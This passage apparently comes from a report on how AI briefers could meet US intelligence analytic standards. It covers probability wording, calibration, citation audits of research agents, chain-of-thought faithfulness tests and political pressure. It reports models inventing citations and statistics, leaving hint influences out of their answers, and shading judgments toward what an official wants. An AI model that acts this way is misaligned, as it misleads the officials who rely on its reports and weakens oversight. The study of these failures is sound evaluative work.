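The port forecast could likewise have a strong or a weak basis. The neighbouring government may have been through 20 similar disputes and closed the port in 12 of them, and the present dispute looks typical. Or the model may have found only one unconfirmed report about the cabinet's plans. The probability might be 60% in both cases, but the minister would want to know what the forecast was based on.

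ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have moderate confidence that the government will likely close the port" breaks the rule, because a reader can't tell whether "moderate" describes the evidence or lowers the odds. An AI briefer could write this instead:

> The government will likely close the port within 90 days (about 60%). Confidence is low because the judgment depends on one unconfirmed report about the cabinet's plans. The port authority's notice to shipping, due in a week, could move the estimate to about 90% or about 30%.

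The number in brackets goes beyond what the directive requires, though nothing in the directive prohibits it.

American agencies don't always state both likelihood and confidence. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election, which included a guide to likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments, giving confidence levels instead. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Readers could reasonably have concluded that the NSA thought the claim was less likely, when it may only have thought the evidence was weaker.

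"Confidence" has no single accepted meaning. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) observe in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define it. ODNI lets analysts base it on their logic, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their understanding of the topic. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low, using an evaluation tool that covers the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. That statement is probably more useful to a customer than the rating.

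Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, proposed a more practical definition of confidence as how far an estimate might shift with new information. Their main case is the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him several probabilities, from 30% or 40% up to 95%, that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama complained that this left him more confused rather than more certain, and settled on 50/50.

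Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities is equivalent to a single number when a decision has to be made at once. If 40% and 80% are equally plausible, the chance is 60%. The chance of drawing a red marble would be the same if one urn held 40% red marbles and another held 80%, and the person drawing didn't know which was which. Four of the figures that Obama reportedly heard, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, average 69%, well above the 50% he chose. A more credible estimate should get more weight in the average, and Friedman and Zeckhauser think analysts should do the weighting because the president is in a poor position to do it.

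Averaging works only when everyone has seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start by giving a war a 5% chance. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should go higher than either analyst. If the two facts are independent signs of war, Bayes' theorem gives about 84%. An operator who averages forecasts from several AI models could make this mistake if each model had read different files.

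The range does matter when the customer can wait. In the port case, suppose that next week's notice is equally likely to move the estimate to 90% or to 30%, and that the minister could still reroute the grain at the same price after reading it. At 90% she would pay 7 million for the precautions. At 30% she would do nothing, at an average cost of 3 million. Waiting therefore costs her 5 million on average, compared with 6 million if she decides today. But if the notice could move the estimate only to 55% or 65%, she would do nothing in either case and gain nothing by waiting. The forecast is 60% in both versions, so she needs a statement about confidence to know whether the delay is worthwhile.

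AI adds some sources of doubt that the older confidence ratings weren't designed to cover. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied how British officials respond to intelligence based partly or wholly on AI. The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and trusted it more when other sources agreed. On that pattern, the minister would more readily believe a model's report that ships were turning back from the port than its explanation of why the government had stopped them. Hughes and colleagues recommended standard terms for the limitations of AI, with technical detail available on request, to keep the main assessment readable.

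### How readers interpret words and numbers

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran one experiment with 481 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, and a second with 624 people. Most non-experts preferred numbers to words, while the analysts split about evenly. Most people in both groups found numbers more informative.

Both groups also confused probability with confidence. A statement of low confidence should widen the range of probabilities readers consider plausible, but it had a larger effect on where they placed the estimate. This is a problem for the rule about separate sentences, because a minister who reads "60%" and then "low confidence" may conclude that the real chance is 45%. An AI briefer can reduce that risk by saying what could move the estimate in each direction and how far, as in the example above.

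Even individuals were sometimes inconsistent in how they interpreted these words. Irwin and Mandel asked participants for a best estimate and for upper and lower bounds on "likely" and "unlikely", with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants gave figures that contradicted each other.

Putting a number beside a probability word seems to help readers interpret it as intended. Mandel and Irwin (2023) showed 1,202 people probabilities as words, as numbers or as both. Numbers, with or without words, produced closer agreement with the official scale than words alone on all three measures. Including numbers also helped people tell low probabilities from high ones.

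Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, compared four ways of presenting ICD 203's terms with their numerical ranges to 924 people. They found less shared understanding than national security communication seems to need. According to a later re-analysis, *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, the study's scoring was arguably too strict. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–70% would have lost marks for being more precise than the official 55–80%, even though 60–70% lies entirely within that range. The re-analysis therefore used a more lenient measure.

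Probability words also carry advice. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and that numbers did the reverse. "It is unlikely that the port will close" and "There is some chance that the port will close" can both describe a 30% chance, but the first directs attention to the port staying open and sounds like a reason to relax, while the second sounds like a reason to prepare. For a briefer that must not argue for a policy, this may be as good a reason to use numbers as their clarity.

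The same study gives less support to the idea that numbers make forecasters more credible. Forecasters who used numbers seemed more credible than those who used words when they gave a low probability to an event that then happened. When the low-probability event didn't happen, forecasters who used words seemed more credible. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

### The objection of false precision

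Many intelligence organisations avoid using numbers to state likelihood. The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could make them look more precise than they are. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone percentages in its products. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what the difference was between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction.

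The difference between a 60% chance and a 70% chance determines whether the trade minister should go ahead with spending 7 million dollars. But Lowenthal asks whether analysts can tell the two apart at all. If they can't, the minister's calculation uses a meaningless number.

Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that US intelligence sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters answered 380 questions about world politics with percentages. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a band, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a percentage, and measured how much worse the Brier score became. The table gives the average increase in the score for all forecasters and for the "superforecasters", the top 2% in each year.

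| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three equal bands, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two equal bands, as with "we judge that" or its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their scores were so low to begin with, and partly because a few questions raise the averages. Their median loss with ICD 203's bands was only 1.7%.

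These results show that forecasters' numbers contain information that coarse categories lose. They are much weaker evidence against ICD 203's own table, which reduced the typical forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. That figure assumes that readers convert each word to the middle of its band, and the experiments on readers suggest that many don't. So the better reason to use numbers is that readers understand them more consistently and can compare them with a threshold. Greater accuracy is a smaller benefit, except for very good forecasters.

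The tournament has other limits as a guide to intelligence work. The forecasters were volunteers, and they all used numbers. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, which is close to the 90 days in the port case, but the study can't show whether precision helps over several years.

The other part of the objection is that officials will trust a number too much. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public. They described proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, and gave the chances either in words or as percentages. If numbers created an illusion of rigour, people who saw them should have been more willing to act and less interested in gathering more information.

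The opposite happened, although not equally in both groups. Among 199 officials who read about a hostage rescue, average support for going ahead was 5.33 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. In the other group, of 208 officials, the overall difference in support was too small to distinguish from chance. One possible explanation for the first result is that officials took "likely" to mean more than the 65% that replaced it.

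Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that when people had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. Numerical estimates may therefore suit forecasters with a measured track record better than those without one.

Confidence ratings can also create false precision. A policy expert interviewed for *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (Kantor, Egan and colleagues, 2017) said that most rating schemes based on one analyst's opinion do this. Kantor and colleagues also asked whether two medium-confidence reports of the same threat should raise or lower a reader's overall confidence, and found no clear answer.

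An AI briefer can meet much of the objection by rounding. About three-quarters of the tournament forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, and few people attempt the precision of a 61.8% chance of closure. Rounding needs more care near 0 and 100%, because a 1% chance of war calls for very different preparations from a 5% chance. The superforecasters also lost the most accuracy at these extremes when the researchers grouped their forecasts.

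### Are a model's numbers reliable?

The minister's calculation assumes that the model is well calibrated. If events it rates 60% likely happen 75% of the time, doing nothing will cost her 7.5 million on average, and she should have bought the precautions. An uncalibrated number can therefore be worse than a vague word, because it gives her a definite reason to make the wrong choice.

The Brier score is a useful test because a forecaster can't improve it, on average, by shading the truth. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is:

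(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is zero when the forecast equals the true chance, and the second depends only on the event. If the port has a 60% chance of closing, a 60% forecast scores 0.16 when it closes and 0.36 when it stays open, an average of 0.24. An 80% forecast would average 0.28, and a 50% forecast would average 0.25.

The outcome at one port can't show whether a model is calibrated. Even 100 separate forecasts of 60% would leave a good deal of doubt, since anywhere from 50 to 70 of the events could easily happen if the model were perfectly calibrated. The minister's threshold is at the edge of that range, so an operator would need several hundred scored forecasts to be fairly sure that events the model rates at 60% don't really happen 70% of the time.

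The operator also has to decide which probability to test. A model can write "60%" in its answer, and it also assigns an internal probability to each token, or fragment of text, it produces. The operator can also ask the same yes-or-no question 100 times and count the answers. These three figures may differ, so good calibration in one doesn't guarantee it in the others.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) examined the internal kind. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports on hacking campaigns, averaging about 3,000 words each. The models had to identify the group responsible, the start of the campaign, the software flaws the hackers exploited and their method of attack. GPT-4o found 87% of the flaws, but only two-thirds of the flaws it listed were correct. Earlier studies had reported better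 results with single sentences or short paragraphs.

Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o. They calculated its confidence in each part of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, then compared that confidence with how often the model was right. The average gap was 13 percentage points for methods of attack, 16 for hacking groups, 25 for campaigns and 28 for software flaws. They describe the models as overconfident. GPT-4o's Brier scores were 0.26 on campaigns and 0.32 on flaws, both worse than the 0.25 a program would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

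Further training on examples of the task reduced the gap for software flaws from 28 points to 18 but raised it for campaigns from 25 to 48. When GPT-4o had to recall the flaws a group had exploited, without a report to read, the gap rose from 15 points to 91.

All three models are now obsolete, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a model of late 2026 would do. The variation between tasks is more likely to remain relevant. One model was off by 13 points on one item and 28 on another in the same reports, so an agency shouldn't assume that calibration on one kind of question carries over to another. Extracting facts from a document is also a different task from forecasting what a government will do.

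A model may also guess when it doesn't know a fact. When Mezzi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall which software flaws a hacking group had exploited, only about 10% of the flaws it named were correct. If the minister asks how many times the neighbour has closed the port before and the model invents a figure, the error could distort every later step of the analysis.

An operator can test for guessing by measuring what share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly were answered wrongly rather than declined. The operator should also count correct answers, because a model that refused every question would have a perfect guessing rate of 0%.

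An AI briefer should admit when it doesn't know a fact, but it should often give a forecast even when the outcome is uncertain. Nobody knows whether the port will close, but ODNI's eighth standard still requires a judgment. A good briefer would give its 60% estimate and explain that it is less confident in it because it has no record of past closures. A model trained to say "I don't know" more often might guess less about facts but also avoid forecasts that the minister needs.

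A model's forecasting skill needs a separate test against people's. In the tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied, untrained individuals averaged a Brier score of 0.189 (lower is better), trained forecasters working in groups 0.136, and superforecasters 0.093. A model's score is comparable with people's only if the model answers the same questions on the same dates, because easier questions produce lower scores. The questions must also be about events that haven't happened yet, since the model's training data may include the outcomes of past events.

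The same test could show how precisely a particular model should state probabilities. An operator could round the model's past forecasts to ICD 203's bands and see whether their score got worse, as the researchers did with people. If it didn't, the model's finer distinctions would be noise, and the briefer should give the minister a rounder number. To check the model's use of words, the operator could ask it for a written judgment and a percentage separately, and count how often "likely" came with a figure outside 55–80%.

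## How can an AI briefer separate evidence from judgment?

When the AI briefer tells the trade minister that its 60% estimate depends on one unconfirmed report, she still doesn't know what the report contained or how much the model added to it. ICD 203 addresses this problem in its standards on sources (1), assumptions and judgments (3), and alternatives (4).

ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption if the argument fails without it or if it fills an important gap in the information, but they don't have to list every one. They should also explain what would happen to the judgment if the assumption proved wrong. Where appropriate, they name indicators, which are observable events that would change the judgment.

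### Taking a paragraph apart

Suppose the AI briefer writes this:

> The cabinet has drawn up plans to close the port, and the port authority is cancelling staff leave to prepare. The government has used closures to win concessions in earlier disputes. It will likely close the port again within 90 days (about 60%).

The paragraph reads well and uses the right probability term. But the model had found only two documents. One was a newspaper article in which an unnamed official said that the cabinet had discussed a closure. The other was a port authority circular that cancelled staff leave for the following month and gave no reason. An answer that followed the standards would separate the parts:

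| Part | What the briefer should tell the minister |
|---|---|
| Reported fact | A newspaper quoted an unnamed official as saying that the cabinet had discussed closing the port. A port authority circular cancels staff leave next month without giving a reason. |
| Source quality | Nobody has confirmed the newspaper's story, and the government may have wanted it published. The circular comes from the port authority itself. |
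| Linchpin assumption | The cabinet can close the port without parliament's approval. If it can't, a closure within 90 days is unlikely. |
| Judgment | The government will likely close the port to foreign ships within 90 days (about 60%). Confidence in this judgment is low. |
| Alternative explanation | The government leaked the discussion as a threat and would rather negotiate. |
| Sign that would change the judgment | The port authority's notice to shipping, due in a week. Restrictions on foreign ships would raise the estimate to about 90%, and a normal schedule would lower it to about 30%. |

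The original paragraph presented a discussion as a plan and added a reason for the cancelled leave. Its sentence about earlier disputes came from neither document. That sentence may be true, but the minister can't check it, so the briefer should leave it out until someone finds a record of past closures. The paragraph also omitted the assumption about parliament. Linchpins are easy to omit because writers see no reason to mention what they take for granted.

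The alternative explanation also affects the number. Suppose the model thinks it equally likely that the cabinet means to close the port and that it is only making a threat. If the chance of closure is 90% in one case and 30% in the other, the overall chance is:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

A minister who believed the paragraph's opening statement that the plans exist could reasonably put the chance near 90%, which is above her 70% threshold for spending 7 million dollars on another route. So a loose paraphrase of one newspaper article could lead her to spend the money, even though the briefer's estimate is below the threshold.

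### Rules for citing sources

Under the first tradecraft standard, analysts describe whatever affects the quality of a source, such as its motives, expertise and access to the information, the age of the information, and the possibility of deception. ODNI's companion directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, gives the detailed rules, including a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source or whenever a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a source.

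Several of its provisions would be hard for an AI briefer to meet. The note should lead to the most original usable source, so a model that read a news agency's summary of the circular should find and cite the circular. A reader who opens the source should see why it matters. If its relevance depends on a second source, the analyst has to explain the connection. The cancelled leave needs such an explanation, because it suggests a closure only when read beside the newspaper article. Analysts also may not add references just to show how widely they searched, which rules out the long list of visited pages that some AI research tools put at the end of an answer.

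ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement about the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most, and where they corroborate or contradict each other. This would help with a common problem in online research. If 20 websites repeat the same newspaper story, a model may find 20 pages that agree but all depend on one anonymous official.

When a source can change or disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. In a crisis, analysts can send out a product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. An AI briefer that answers in seconds could use the same exception, but its operator would have to save the pages as they appeared when the model retrieved them.

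On 2 December 2024, ODNI signed a more specific standard, ICS 206-01, on citing public information, commercial data and open-source intelligence, which is drawn from the other two. The standard covers all-source analysis as well as specialist open-source reports. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. MeriTalk reported that ODNI attributed the update to the growth of public and commercial data and the increasing usefulness of AI.

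The 2017 version did not mention AI. According to Pangea Research's guide to the new version, it treats an AI tool as a source, which analysts must cite in enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. The model version, prompt and settings all matter because changing any of them can change the output. When a data provider isn't the original source, the citation should also record who created the data, where it is hosted and what the provider changed. ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that the guidance lets agencies cite a model's inferences, judgments or scores and how the model produced them.

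Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's sample description of a generative AI source. The description names an invented platform and includes the prompt, which asked for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader can learn from it how someone obtained the text, but not whether the text is accurate or whether National Geographic published the cited articles.

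Pangea Research compares a model's training data to a human source's access, and the model's accuracy rate to the source's reliability. The comparison is useful but hard to apply, since developers seldom disclose all their training data and a model's accuracy varies from task to task. A better practice would be to cite the model for its own contribution, such as a translation or a forecast, and the original document for each fact. That would also satisfy the older rule to cite the most original source.

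### Where a model's sentences come from

A sentence in an AI briefer's answer may restate a document the model has retrieved, repeat something it learned in training, or express an inference. All three can appear in the same confident prose. Training doesn't normally record which text a particular fact came from, so if an official asks for the source of a remembered claim, the model can only search for a document that supports it or invent one. Human analysts also forget where they read things, but their colleagues can usually search the files those analysts used.

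A single sentence can mix information from different origins. *ReportBench* (2025), a test of research agents on academic survey tasks, describes a case in which OpenAI's Deep Research credited a paper with work by a researcher named Kulkarni. Kulkarni had published on the subject, but that publication was not among the report's references. *ReportBench* suggests that the model may have seen similar material in training and attached it to the wrong paper. In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a nonexistent web address for a claim about counting bus passengers.

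Software can catch the invented address by trying to open it. The Kulkarni error is harder to catch because the cited paper is real, and someone has to read it to see that it doesn't contain the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats whether a source exists and whether it supports a claim as separate problems.

Knowledge from training can still help a model forecast, for example if it has absorbed many accounts of trade disputes. The mistake is presenting that background as reported fact. The briefer could write that governments often threaten closures without carrying them out, and label the sentence as unchecked general knowledge. The label should come from a log of the pages the model retrieved, because a model can't reliably label a sentence whose source it can't trace.

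In his Belfer Center paper, Gerald McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, listed what an AI tool would need to do to meet the standards on assumptions, judgments and alternatives. It would have to cite documents that the analyst could open, mark exact quotations, and separate facts from descriptions that interpret them. His example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A summary that says only that the suspect drove "evasively" replaces the facts with an interpretation. The tool should list what the suspect did, then explain that such behaviour may indicate an attempt to detect surveillance, and cite a source for that claim. If a later report showed that someone else had been driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

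McMahon thought AI tools might well be able to meet these conditions. His 2024 paper recommended an experiment but did not report one, so it offers a list of requirements rather than evidence about performance. He also proposed that ICD 203 require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

Models will now usually follow his suggested format if the prompt asks for headings marked "information", "assumptions" and "judgments". The sentences under "information" may still not match the documents, and several audits have tested whether they do.

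### How often citations support the claim

The largest of these audits, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), tested research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with citations. The researchers gave 14 models a set of 130 research questions. Software extracted each citation and the claim attached to it, then fetched the cited page. The researchers checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A model made the last two checks, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions about factual support to calibrate it.

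For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The pages supported the claims much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A minister who clicked on a few links would usually find a real page about the port, and might not notice that it didn't support the claim.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed the factual check.

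| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

This is awkward for an AI briefer, because ICD 203 also requires analysts to use all the relevant information available. More searching might find the port authority's circular, but could also make the model more likely to confuse one document with another. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models lose track of facts when they have to combine many passages. The experiment shows the decline but doesn't establish that this is the cause.

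The method may make the models look worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that placed its own inference before a cited fact could fail the check. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. Other tests have produced higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that citation accuracy on an earlier benchmark of 100 research tasks was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another set of 100 tasks, though, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions and scoring rules, and developers have released stronger models since, so none of these figures reliably estimates how a current AI briefer would perform.

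Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that have adequate support. If a briefer made ten claims that needed citations, cited one correctly and left the other nine uncited, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%. An operator should measure both, because a minister needs to know about missing citations as well as wrong ones.

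Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured recall in three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks and found 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In each system, several AI agents pass information along a chain. One searches, another writes notes on the results, and a main agent assembles the final report. The researchers could find where an error began by comparing each agent's sentences with the material it had received.

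In AI-Q, 3.8% of the short extracts from single documents were wrong or misleading, while 70.8% of the sampled sentences in notes that combined several documents had faults. But the main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 30% of its errors were claims that its material didn't fully support, and the rest were citation faults, such as using an uncited note or dropping a source. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original documents, which the rule about original sources is meant to prevent.

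TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, repeatedly cited a real source for an invented statistic. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality. An official who judged the two systems by how good their reports seemed would have had little warning that TrajectoryKit supported so few of its claims.

These measurements contain some error. The researchers used a model to classify the faults, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences.

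Hirsch and colleagues also tried two repairs to AI-Q on a larger set of 50 questions. One gave the main agent extracts from the documents in place of the combined notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall from about 64.5% to about 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so chance may account for some of the gain in recall. Report quality did not change noticeably with either repair, but about three in ten claims still lacked adequate support.

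For the port, the extract method would give the model the official's exact words when it wrote the final paragraph, so it would be less likely to change "discussed" into "drawn up plans". The operator could then have a second model or an analyst compare each factual sentence with the passage cited for it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that systems should link individual claims to their evidence in this way and show contradictions between sources instead of obscuring them. It also argues that checking must take little effort, which matters a great deal to an official with 20 minutes. A briefer could limit the full check to the facts that the main judgment depends on.

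### Does the explanation show how the model reached its answer?

Checking citations can establish that the newspaper article exists and contains the official's words, but not that the model used the article to reach 60%. The model might have taken the figure from an old ministry paper in the same folder and found reasons for it afterwards. The minister would then mistake a repeat of the ministry's estimate for new support for it.

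Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In a common test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one of the wrong options. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the professor, its chain of thought has apparently left out an important cause of the answer.

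*Lie to Me* (2026) compared what models wrote in their reasoning with what they put in their answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. The figures were 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An official usually reads only the answer and so may never see the most informative part of the explanation. An operator who saves the reasoning could at least check it for influences that the answer leaves out.

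The study's overall rates are less certain. One automatic scoring method rated 69.7% of the explanations faithful and another rated 82.6% faithful, and the two differed by 43 points on hints that tested for sycophancy. Only a much larger scoring error could explain the difference between 93% and zero.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that mentioning the hint is the right test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it. This is a reasonable objection to treating every omission as concealment. A model might also mention a hint while comparing answers at the end, even if the hint had no effect on its reasoning. The study used models with between three and eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so its results may not apply to much larger ones. An omitted influence still matters to the minister, even if the rest of the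 explanation is accurate, because she might have discounted the answer had she known about it.

McMahon drew on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that an AI system's explanation should correctly reflect the process that produced its output. This may be the hardest of his conditions to meet, but an operator can test part of it without relying on what the model writes about itself. If the briefer's explanation is that its estimate depends on the newspaper article, the operator can remove the article and ask again several times, to allow for random variation. If the estimate stays at 60%, it did not depend much on the article. The operator could also change the assumption about parliament and see whether the forecast falls as predicted.

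Nobody can run this test on a human analyst, because a person can't unread an article. The test would give the third tradecraft standard a firmer basis in AI than it has in human work, at least for the few assumptions and sources that matter most, but it wouldn't show whether the model was right to rely on them. The written explanation is still useful for that, because an analyst can assess it as an argument whether or not it accurately describes how the model reasoned.

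### Alternatives worth considering

The rule on alternatives is particularly important when a judgment is very uncertain or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. ODNI asks analysts to discuss things such as each alternative's assumptions, likelihood and implications, and to name indicators that would make it more or less likely.

A language model can list ten explanations for the cabinet leak in a few seconds. Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, warned in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026, that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. She thinks analysts may give these hypotheses too much weight because they sound authoritative. She also thinks AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretation, which would discourage dissent.

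These two worries are compatible. A model could offer ten well-written explanations that all assume the government is acting rationally in a trade dispute, and miss the possibility that a minister leaked the discussion to damage a rival. Pfaff presents an argument, not an experiment showing how often this happens, but he identifies a weakness in treating the number of alternatives as a sign of careful work. An analyst needs some effort to think of three serious alternatives, while a model can produce any number on request.

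McMahon's paper offers a better test, which requires an alternative to be plausible, to meet the same rules on evidence and assumptions as the main judgment, and to come with an explanation of why it was less persuasive. For a forecast, the alternative should also lead the customer to expect something different. The threat explanation meets that condition because it implies a normal shipping notice and a 30% chance of closure. The minister would not need another explanation of the leak that implied the same notice and the same chance of closure.

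Pfaff recommends combining several AI models with human judgment and encouraging dissent through methods such as devil's advocacy. The order of work may also matter, because an analyst who lists possible explanations before reading the model's answer can't have copied them from it. An operator could get some of the same benefit by giving a second model only the source documents, not the first model's conclusion, and asking it what the government might be doing.

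She would also require products to identify AI contributions and describe the prompts that produced them. That would help a reviewer find where a bad hypothesis entered the analysis, but the minister still wouldn't know which statements to trust. People and models can both write unsupported guesses or quote documents exactly, so the product also has to label the evidence for its statements.

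## Does an AI briefer hold its conclusion when the official wants another?

An AI briefer could cite every source correctly and still move its estimate towards the answer an official hopes for. ODNI's ICD 203 forbids this in its standard of political independence, under which a preference for a policy must not influence analysts' judgments.

Suppose the trade minister has told parliament that the neighbouring government is about to close the port and that she will reroute the grain. The briefer puts the chance of closure at 60%, but rerouting is worth its cost only at 70% or above, so she has a political reason to want a higher estimate. A briefer that met the standard would keep its estimate at 60% unless she gave it new evidence.

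### How officials politicize analysis

According to Curlee, a former CIA analyst, Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* argues that politicization usually begins outside the intelligence agencies. A leader oversells a policy, stakes their credibility on a threat, and then needs the analysis to match. Curlee describes four forms this pressure can take.

In direct manipulation, an official demands a different conclusion or appoints people who will provide it. In 1967 General William Westmoreland reduced estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam to show progress, over the objections of the CIA analyst Samuel Adams. Months later, the Tet Offensive showed that the figures were too low. In a smaller case in Baghdad in March 2005, a general sat down at Curlee's laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks and told her to print the rest for his call with the president.

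In indirect politicization, officials signal the answer they want without ordering it, through repeated requests, the questions they choose and the people they agree to see. Curlee's example is the pressure under Presidents Nixon and Ford for harsher judgments of Soviet strategic weapons. She thinks this form is probably the hardest to prove, because analysts who give in can tell themselves that they were persuaded.

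Officials who cherry-pick intelligence bypass the analysts' work without changing it. Before the Iraq war, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans passed raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels. Retaliation, as in the recent firings and revoked clearances, targets the workforce as well as individual judgments.

Each form has a counterpart in an AI system, though none is an exact match.

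| Pressure on analysts | Counterpart in an AI system | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | The operator gives the model a standing instruction to reach or avoid a conclusion. | An analyst can take a complaint to the ombuds. A model might refuse, but if it complies, the official reading the answer usually can't see the instruction. |
| Indirect politicization | The official's question hints at the answer they want. | Pressure on an agency builds up over months. A single sentence may be enough to move a model, even if the official didn't mean it as pressure. |
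| Cherry-picking | The operator limits which documents the model can find, or the official repeats the question and keeps the best answer. | The Pentagon needed an office full of people to do this. One person with a model can do it in an afternoon. |
| Retaliation | The operator retrains or replaces a model that gives unwelcome answers. | Replacing one model doesn't frighten the others, but it can remove the unwelcome judgment completely, whereas a dismissed analyst's colleagues still remember it. |

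A hint may affect an answer even if the briefer doesn't openly agree with the official. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists less obvious kinds of sycophancy, such as leaving out an uncomfortable caveat, matching the user's level of certainty, or asking leading questions that guide the user towards the conclusion they prefer. In the port case, the briefer could keep the 60% figure but drop the sentence about low confidence.

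Curlee also cites the scholar Richard Betts, who observed that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicization when they simply disagree. With a model, an operator can check whether the pressure changed the answer by asking the same question with and without the hint.

### The hospital experiment

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, ran this kind of test on 14 models, using a problem with a known answer. They invented 60 months of price data for six departments at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. In this data, mergers raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in the other three. The increases built up gradually, and the researchers added seasonal swings, random shocks and missing records to make them harder to find.

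By the end of the period, the average effect across all six departments was 4.17%. A competent analyst who averaged over every month after the mergers would have found about 2%, because the effect was smaller in the early months.

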